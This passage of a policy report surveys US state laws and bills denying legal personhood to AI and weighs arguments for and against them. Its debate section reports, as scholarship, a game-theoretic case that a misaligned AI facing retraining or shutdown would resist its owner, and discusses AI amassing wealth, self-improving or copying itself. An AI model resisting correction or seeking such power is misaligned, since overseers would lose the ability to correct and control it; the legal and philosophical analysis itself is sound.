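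The last rule makes someone responsible in the AI's place, which North Dakota's law does not do. The bill would also let courts hold a subsidiary's parent company or main backers liable if the subsidiary was deliberately underfunded to avoid paying damages. Owners could not escape liability by labelling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained".

The bill did not pass, and Amato filed it again for 2026. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* describes nearly identical provisions and notes the resemblance to the 2025 bill. The 2026 bill does not seem to have become law either. Both summaries deal only with AI, so the Missouri bill with Utah's eleven categories was presumably a separate measure.

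Ohio's House Bill 469, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett sponsored, came later in 2025 than Missouri's bill and closely resembles it. It denies as a matter of law that AI can have "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". The Missouri summary has the same odd phrase, and both bills bar AI from owning property and holding company office, so one very likely derives from the other or both from a common draft.

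*Ohio House Bill 469*, an online commentary, notes that the Ohio bill defines AI broadly. The definition covers any program or machine that can imitate human thinking, for instance by learning or solving problems, so it would probably include a chess program. It applies whether or not the system is called artificial general intelligence.

Claggett's reasons involve both liability and theology. *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI*, an NPR report (Kaste, 2026), reports that Claggett wanted to stop people and companies from shifting their culpability to AI, and traced moral culpability to "our Western Judeo-Christian law". When asked how anyone could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, Claggett cited *imago Dei*, the doctrine that human beings are made in God's image.

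The comedian Stephen Colbert devoted a monologue to Ohio's bill, but it was still in its first House committee in late November 2026, according to the Ohio Legislature's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*. It will lapse when the current General Assembly ends on 31 December unless both chambers pass it first.

Wisconsin's Assembly Bill 959 would have barred AI systems from marrying or holding any other legal rights or responsibilities, and would have declared them not conscious, sentient or self-aware. Lawmakers considered it in early 2026 but did not enact it. AI Frontiers quotes phrases from the Missouri and Ohio bills as also appearing in the Wisconsin bill, which suggests that the three bills are related.

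Oklahoma came closest to passing a fifth law. Representative Cody Maynard's bill passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026. Maynard told reporters that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", and he said in Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* that the main purpose was to make sure companies "can't shift off any accidents onto the AI". Another concern was people trying to marry AI companions. The September count of enacted laws does not include the bill, and Oklahoma's session had to end in May, so the bill almost certainly died in the Senate.

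| State | Year | Form | Scope | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | Personhood ban | AI, nature, animals, objects | Law |
| North Dakota | 2023 | Definitional exclusion | AI, nature, animals, objects | Law |
| Utah | 2024 | Personhood ban | AI and ten other categories | Law |
| Washington, South Carolina, Missouri | 2025–26 | Personhood ban | Utah's eleven categories | Apparently lapsed |
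| Missouri (HB 1462, HB 1769) | 2025, 2026 | All three kinds of clause | AI only | First bill failed, second apparently lapsed |
| Ohio | 2025 | Personhood ban and non-sentience declaration | AI only | In House committee in late November |
| Wisconsin | 2026 | Personhood ban and non-sentience declaration | AI only | Failed |
| Oklahoma | 2026 | Personhood ban | AI only | Passed House, apparently lapsed |
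| Tennessee | 2026 | Definitional exclusion | AI, software and machines | Law |

### How far the states are working together

*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* reports that many exclusion bills share nearly identical text and that there is "ample evidence of coordination across state lines". The copying is beyond serious doubt, but coordination is harder to establish, because a legislator can copy a published statute without speaking to anyone in the state that passed it. The post does not name an organisation that supplies the text. The Regulatory Review treats the matching Utah lists as model legislation, which is common in American lawmaking, but does not say whose model it was.

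Claggett, at least, sees the bills as some kind of joint effort, and told Kaste that if enough states passed them, Congress might take it as a signal to ban legal personhood for AI nationwide.

Tennessee is an exception because its list has a local history and its law shows no sign of borrowing from Idaho's or Utah's. At least some of the spread therefore comes from legislators reacting separately to the same news.

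### From rivers to machines

Since North Dakota acted, the main target of these bills has shifted from nature and animals to AI. AI Frontiers calls AI "almost an afterthought" in the early laws, and Idaho passed its ban before the release of ChatGPT. The sponsors in Idaho and Utah talked mostly about rivers, trees and livestock, and Christensen's reading in North Dakota also began with rivers. Since 2025, most new bills have been about AI, and their sponsors talk about liability, marriage and chatbots. Washington's bill shows that the earlier concern about nature and animals persists.

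Democratic opposition also seems to have weakened. Democrats cast 34 of the 39 votes against the Idaho and Utah laws, by Liebman's count. In 2026, Republicans held about three quarters of the seats in Tennessee's House and about four fifths in Oklahoma's, so the votes of 93 to 2 and 94 to 2 must have included many Democrats. Taking nature out of the bills probably helped, since a Democrat who wants legal rights for a lake may not want them for software. North Dakota's unanimous Senate vote doesn't fit this explanation well, because its list of exclusions includes nature, but senators there may have thought a definition was harmless.

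The newest proposal comes from Representative Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat from Lexington, Kentucky. In September 2026, she announced a bill to confirm that AI cannot be considered a person or serve as a shield from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Camuel is concerned about defendants who blame the software they used, according to Buczek (2026, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*). Minnesota lawmakers have considered a narrower measure that would deny free speech rights to AI agents (National Constitution Center, 2026, *Minnesota considers banning free speech rights for artificial intelligence agents*).

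North Dakota's legislature next meets in regular session in January 2027. The 2026 surveys of exclusion bills include no new North Dakota bill, but they came out months before the session, and it is uncertain whether any legislator has one ready.

Federal efforts to override state AI laws would probably not affect most of these measures. In his December 2025 executive order, President Trump objected to a patchwork of state rules that makes compliance harder for companies, but the order did not address personhood, as Straight Arrow News notes. A definition like North Dakota's imposes no requirements on AI companies. Missouri's bill would be more likely to be affected because it would require owners to supervise their systems and report serious harm to the authorities.

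## Should a state rule out legal personhood for AI in advance?

Few people on either side want today's AI systems to become legal persons. Heather Alexander and Lucius Caviola, who argue in AI Frontiers against the exclusion bills, accept that current large language models probably shouldn't have that status. The dispute is over whether legislatures should decide now about systems that don't exist yet. Most people writing about this dispute have Idaho, Utah or Ohio in mind, and several of their arguments matter much less for a definition like North Dakota's.

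### Human dignity

Many sponsors argue that only human beings can be persons, because of human dignity or because God created them. Tammy Nichols, who sponsored Idaho's ban, told the law professor Sital Kalantry in an email that natural rights are "rooted in human dignity and the Creator—not algorithms" (quoted in Kalantry, *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, 2025). In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026), Ehrett argues that American law historically reserved rights such as free speech for human beings because of beliefs about their created nature. Ehrett's account also suggests a reason to act early. Law develops by analogy, so a lawyer could build a plausible claim for AI on the rights that corporations already have.

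In *Why States Are Right To Reject AI Legal Personhood*, an opinion piece for *The Epoch Times*, Terjesen and Ryall (2026) draw on Aristotle to reach a similar conclusion. In their account, animals can store and recombine impressions of the world, but only humans have *nous*, the ability to grasp abstract ideas such as justice. They argue that a child who understands fairness can apply it to a case no definition anticipated, while an AI only produces text that resembles how people have talked about fairness. They add that Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, proved that finding patterns in observations cannot replace reasoning about causes. In their view, the capacity to deliberate about what is right is the only coherent basis for legal personhood.

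Pearl's result supports Terjesen and Ryall's argument less than they suggest, because it limits only what a system can learn by watching, and an AI agent can also run experiments. Corporations are a bigger problem for the argument, since they are legal persons but have no *nous*. Terjesen and Ryall reply that a corporation is a vehicle for organising human action, with directors and executives who answer for it. That is fair, but it implies that the law sometimes grants personhood because it is useful, and AI personhood might one day be useful too.

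Even if personhood rests on moral capacity, AI might qualify. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) start from the philosopher John Rawls's view that a person is someone with a sense of justice and a conception of a good life. They argue that neither requires sentience, so an AI that feels nothing could in principle have both. They don't think any current system has both, or that future systems will acquire them by accident.

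The dignity argument does little to support North Dakota's wording. The state's definition of "person" includes government agencies, so being a person in this sense does not imply human dignity. The rights that the law's religious supporters had in mind are mostly in the state constitution, to which the definition does not apply.

### Shifting the blame

The liability argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on any view of human nature. In *Of, For, and By the People*, Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017) rejected a suggestion in the European Parliament that advanced robots might become "electronic persons", calling the idea "morally unnecessary and legally troublesome". They noted that earlier legal fictions of personhood had sometimes led to abuse or incoherence, and they thought the difficulty of holding an electronic person to account outweighed any moral interest that personhood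 might protect. Terjesen and Ryall imagine chains of shell companies, each owned by an AI, with no human at the end for a victim to sue.

Kalantry focuses on who would pay for harm an AI causes. When a company becomes a legal person, the people behind it usually stop being liable for its debts. Victims can accept this because the company has assets of its own, but an AI has none. A legislature could require an AI to carry insurance or a bond, but nobody can say how much would be enough because nobody yet knows how much harm AI can do. Courts can sometimes make a company's owners pay, but they rarely do.

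A legislature could, however, make an AI liable without releasing its developer from responsibility. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* points out that the law can already hold several parties responsible for the same harm, and that a blanket ban on AI liability does nothing to clarify what a company is liable for. The ban could even discourage later lawmakers from working out who should pay. AI Frontiers adds that an autonomous agent might cause harm when no human being or company was negligent. In that case, the victim would be better off suing an AI with assets than having no one to sue.

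Kalantry opposes AI personhood but also describes a more direct way to stop defendants from blaming an AI for the harm it causes. California has barred them from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, which removes that defense without deciding who is a person. North Dakota's definition does less, since a company can still argue that nobody was at fault.

### Would property make an AI keep the law?

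A court can't deter an AI with a fine if the AI owns nothing. Salib and Goldstein (2026) build the most developed case for AI rights around this point in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They are concerned with future systems that can do most human work, plan strategically and pursue goals that differ from ours. Their argument does not require these systems to be conscious.

Under present law, such a system would be its developer's property. An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent is worth much less to the owner than a replacement with 80 percent overlap, so the owner has a reason to retrain it or switch it off, and the AI has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither attacked. A law against switching the AI off would not help much,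 because the AI could not trust people to obey it. A peace contract would be no better, because nobody would be left to sue after a serious breach.

"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs done to them. People could then give an AI computing power in exchange for, say, a cancer cure, and both sides would gain from each deal. In the paper's worked example, a side that destroys the other scores 10 points, while each round of honest trade gives both sides 4. Three rounds of trade therefore give each side 12 points, more than it would get by attacking.

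This result depends on how the game treats a late attack. After two rounds of trade each side has 8 points, and peace holds only if a side that attacks in the last round finishes with less than 12. The attacker therefore can't keep its 8 points and add 10 more. If it could finish with 18, neither side could trust the other even in the first round. Trade with no foreseeable end would largely avoid this problem. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge another weakness, that a side expecting an attack still does best to attack.

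The argument also works only if people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, which means that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything. An AI that is very good at research gives up valuable research time when it maintains servers, so it may pay people to do that work. They accept that this does not hold for an AI so powerful that it doesn't face this tradeoff, or for one that competes with human beings for the energy they need to live.

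Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues for the same rights on economic grounds. It suggests that AI workers could bring growth on the scale of a new Industrial Revolution, and that their lack of legal rights is an obstacle to that growth.

None of this could happen in North Dakota without new legislation, which was already true before 2023. Salib and Goldstein themselves doubt that judges would enforce an AI's contracts against written law. The 2023 definition would only give the drafters of new legislation one more line to write. Salib and Goldstein also argue that granting rights early would show AIs that people intend to cooperate, because people would be giving something up. By the same reasoning, an exclusion law would suggest that people don't intend to cooperate, but only weakly, because a legislature gives up almost nothing by passing a definition.

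A state might also get some of the benefit of AI personhood without granting it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes legal scholar Gabriel Weil's proposal that trusted human intermediaries hold contractual rights for an AI's benefit. The AI would have a reason to behave well but no standing in court. North Dakota's definition would not forbid this, because the rights would belong to the intermediaries.

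### Wealth, power and copies

The most serious objection to Salib and Goldstein is that property would make a dangerous AI more dangerous, because it could buy computing power to improve itself, or weapons and political influence. They reply that rights would increase the danger only if a moderately powerful AI used them to grow until it neither feared people nor gained from trading with them. An AI already that powerful would not need the rights, and a weak one could not do much with them.

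The reply depends heavily on the assumption in Salib and Goldstein's model that conflict with a moderately powerful AI is practically certain if it has no rights. Granting it rights could then hardly make conflict more likely. Someone who expects people to keep control of such systems by other means has much more to lose from granting rights. Salib and Goldstein would at least attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on self-improvement without human oversight and a requirement to disclose how the AI uses its computing power.

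AI Frontiers prefers narrower measures, such as barring AI from bank accounts or the stock market. It also notes that a sufficiently powerful AI might gather wealth without any legal status. North Dakota's law offers limited protection against this, because a human owner can still hold the assets and follow the AI's instructions.

If AI systems could vote, one company could swing an election by making enough copies. But personhood need not include the right to vote. North Dakota's definition makes corporations persons, and they can't vote. Legal persons have also had unequal rights for much of American history. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, told Straight Arrow News that only white men of a certain class and property once had full rights.

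Copying is harder to handle in contract and property law. If an AI signs a contract and then makes a thousand copies of itself, a court has to decide which of them is bound by it. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AI systems have an inalienable right to own their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the computing power they need to exist, but it leaves how to tell one copy from another to later debate. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to reproduce, because unsupervised copies could quickly outnumber human beings. This is a good reason not to grant AIs personhood until someone has worked out whether each copy counts as a separate person.

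### Companies run by AI

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes counting companies instead of individual AI systems. Each company would be an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, owned by humans and run by AI systems. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name, so outsiders would deal with one legal person however many AI copies worked inside it. Every official act would need a secure digital certificate so that a court could trace the act to the company and its human owners.

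The certificate would also give the AIs a reason to watch one another. An AI manager needs the company's money and computing power to pursue its goals, so it would be careful about letting other systems use them. A public registry could show, for example, that a particular agent has authority to commit the company to at most $10,000. Arbel and colleagues expect badly run A-corps to go out of business, leaving companies that have stable goals and would respond to fines. That may be optimistic, since a badly run company can do a lot of harm before it fails. They also think the law would eventually have to make registration compulsory, because an AI that wanted to avoid responsibility wouldn't register voluntarily.

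According to Liebman's summary, Linda Halsey argued in the Idaho Law Review in 2024 that Idaho should repeal its ban because it conflicts with the legal personhood of such "autonomous corporations", which operate through AI. If an AI makes all of a company's decisions, it can in practice use the company's rights. Idaho must then either allow this despite the ban or deny personhood to a company that is otherwise ordinary.

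Idaho could reply that the company is the person and the AI only works for it, just as a chief executive works for a corporation without becoming it. The text of Idaho's statute, which Blomquist and Long reproduce, is less clear because it protects any corporation that Idaho law recognised before 1 July 2022. A court would probably read this as covering corporations in general, but an opponent of AI-run companies could argue that it covers only those that existed on that date.

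North Dakota largely avoids the conflict because its definition has no cut-off date and counts organizations as persons. An A-corp would have more trouble with the state's rule that the manager of a limited liability company must be an adult human being. Legislators could change that rule without amending the 2023 act. Tennessee also excludes AI from its definition of "person", but Arbel and colleagues cite it as one of two states that recognize organizations governed by software.

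### Why corporations and not AI?

Liebman argues that the Idaho and Utah bans fit neither of the main theories of legal personhood. Biology is irrelevant under the orthodox theory, but Walt Brooks, the sponsor of Utah's ban, told senators that it "identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it". Under the bundle theory, there is no obvious reason to withhold every right and duty from AI. Yet neither ban removes personhood from corporations. Liebman concludes that the line between persons and nonpersons reflects political values, and that it makes animals and nature easier to exploit.

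Kalantry finds a similar inconsistency. Sponsors in Idaho and Utah defend personhood for embryos because embryos are genetically human and deny it to AI because AI isn't, but corporations are legal persons without being genetically human. Kalantry still opposes AI personhood, using the legal scholar Jessica Berg's theory that something nonhuman may become a person if it has interests of its own, as a being that can suffer does, or if its personhood benefits society. Corporations meet the second condition, and Kalantry thinks AI currently meets neither. The sponsors' reasoning may therefore be poor even if excluding AI is defensible for now.

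The charge is weaker against North Dakota, whose definition doesn't claim that only human beings are persons. A legislature can define a word for its own statutes without adopting a theory of personhood. It still needs a reason for what it excludes, though, and the same reason can't cover everything on the list. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, sees a fundamental difference between AI's claims and Christopher Stone's well-known argument for giving trees and rivers legal standing, but North Dakota's definition treats them alike.

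The definition also merges two kinds of personhood that *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes. The law creates corporations and can abolish them, so it can give them whatever rights are convenient. Human beings exist independently of the law, which recognises them as persons because of facts about them, such as their dignity. Giving a future AI corporate-style personhood might be useful even if the AI had no moral claim to the kind humans have. If it did have such a claim, corporate-style personhood would not be enough, because a legislature could take it away when it stopped being convenient.

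Alexander and colleagues expect problems if the law keeps treating every AI as an object. People may want to leave money to a companion robot, marry it or set it free, and courts could issue contradictory rulings. North Dakota's exclusion covers both kinds of person with one word, so it gives courts no way to distinguish these cases. The exclusion would not prevent a law against cruelty to AI systems, just as excluding animals does not repeal the laws against cruelty to them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that artificial persons should have the same rights as human beings, because the two would differ so much in how they persist and what they need. If they are right, AI persons would need their own statutes, which North Dakota's definition allows.

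### Could the law lock in a mistake?

Tony Rost objects in The Regulatory Review that each of these laws "closes the question of AI personhood permanently". None has an expiry date or requires lawmakers to review the science. In a survey of 582 AI researchers, the median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade. Rost doesn't think the figure justifies protecting AI now, but argues that a law should include a way to correct it if the evidence changes.

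Alexander and Simon (2025), in *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future*, make a similar case against Ohio's bill. They contrast it with the model American law on brain death, which relies on medical signs that experts review, whereas under the Ohio bill no test could ever show that an AI was conscious. They also worry that the bill's broad definition of AI might cover a brain implant and cast doubt on the patient's right to marry. North Dakota's law should not cause that problem, because it counts every human being as an individual and therefore as a person.

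Much of this criticism does not apply to North Dakota's law. Its definition of "person" does not mention consciousness, so no discovery about AI minds could prove it false. A later legislature can also repeal or override it. However, lawmakers left the exclusion unchanged when they amended the same section of the code in 2025, so there seems to be little urgency to change it.

Rost's better argument is that exclusion laws may lead officials to treat questions about AI minds as settled. Rost compares them to a 1996 law in which Congress barred the federal Centers for Disease Control from using funds to promote gun control. Research on gun violence remained legal, but funding for it fell by 96 percent and stayed low for 24 years. The comparison is loose, as Rost partly admits, because the exclusion laws don't address research funding. It is even looser for North Dakota's law, because its definition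 never mentions minds.

Rost suggests a ten-year expiry date, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed. An expiry date would make little legal difference in North Dakota. If the exclusion lapsed, the law would return to what it was in 2022, when AI systems were not persons either. But legislators would have to discuss the question again, which might be worthwhile because the first House hearing lasted ten minutes.

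*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* argues that lawmakers should avoid lasting commitments while experts disagree. The post takes no firm position on whether AI personhood would make people safer. AI Frontiers suggests trying limited forms of legal status on a small scale. North Dakota's law is compatible with most of this advice, although a trial would need its own statute.

Supporters of early exclusion can answer that waiting has risks too. The Idaho Freedom Foundation, a conservative policy group, defended Idaho's ban as a response to trends that were "only escalating". A better version of this argument is that rights are easier to grant later than to take back. Salib and Goldstein consider this the best objection to granting rights early, but they expect people to unite against AI rights if AI systems do something frightening. That may be true after a sudden disaster, but it is less convincing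 if AI systems gradually become owners, employers and lenders on whom many people depend.

The definition's main drawback is that it makes it harder for a judge to recognise an AI as a person before the legislature does. Liebman would consider this a loss, and urges courts not to leave personhood to legislatures that have handled it badly. For AI, though, it seems better for the legislature to act first. A judge can decide only the case at hand, while a workable form of AI personhood would also need rules on assets, copies and who pays when something goes wrong.
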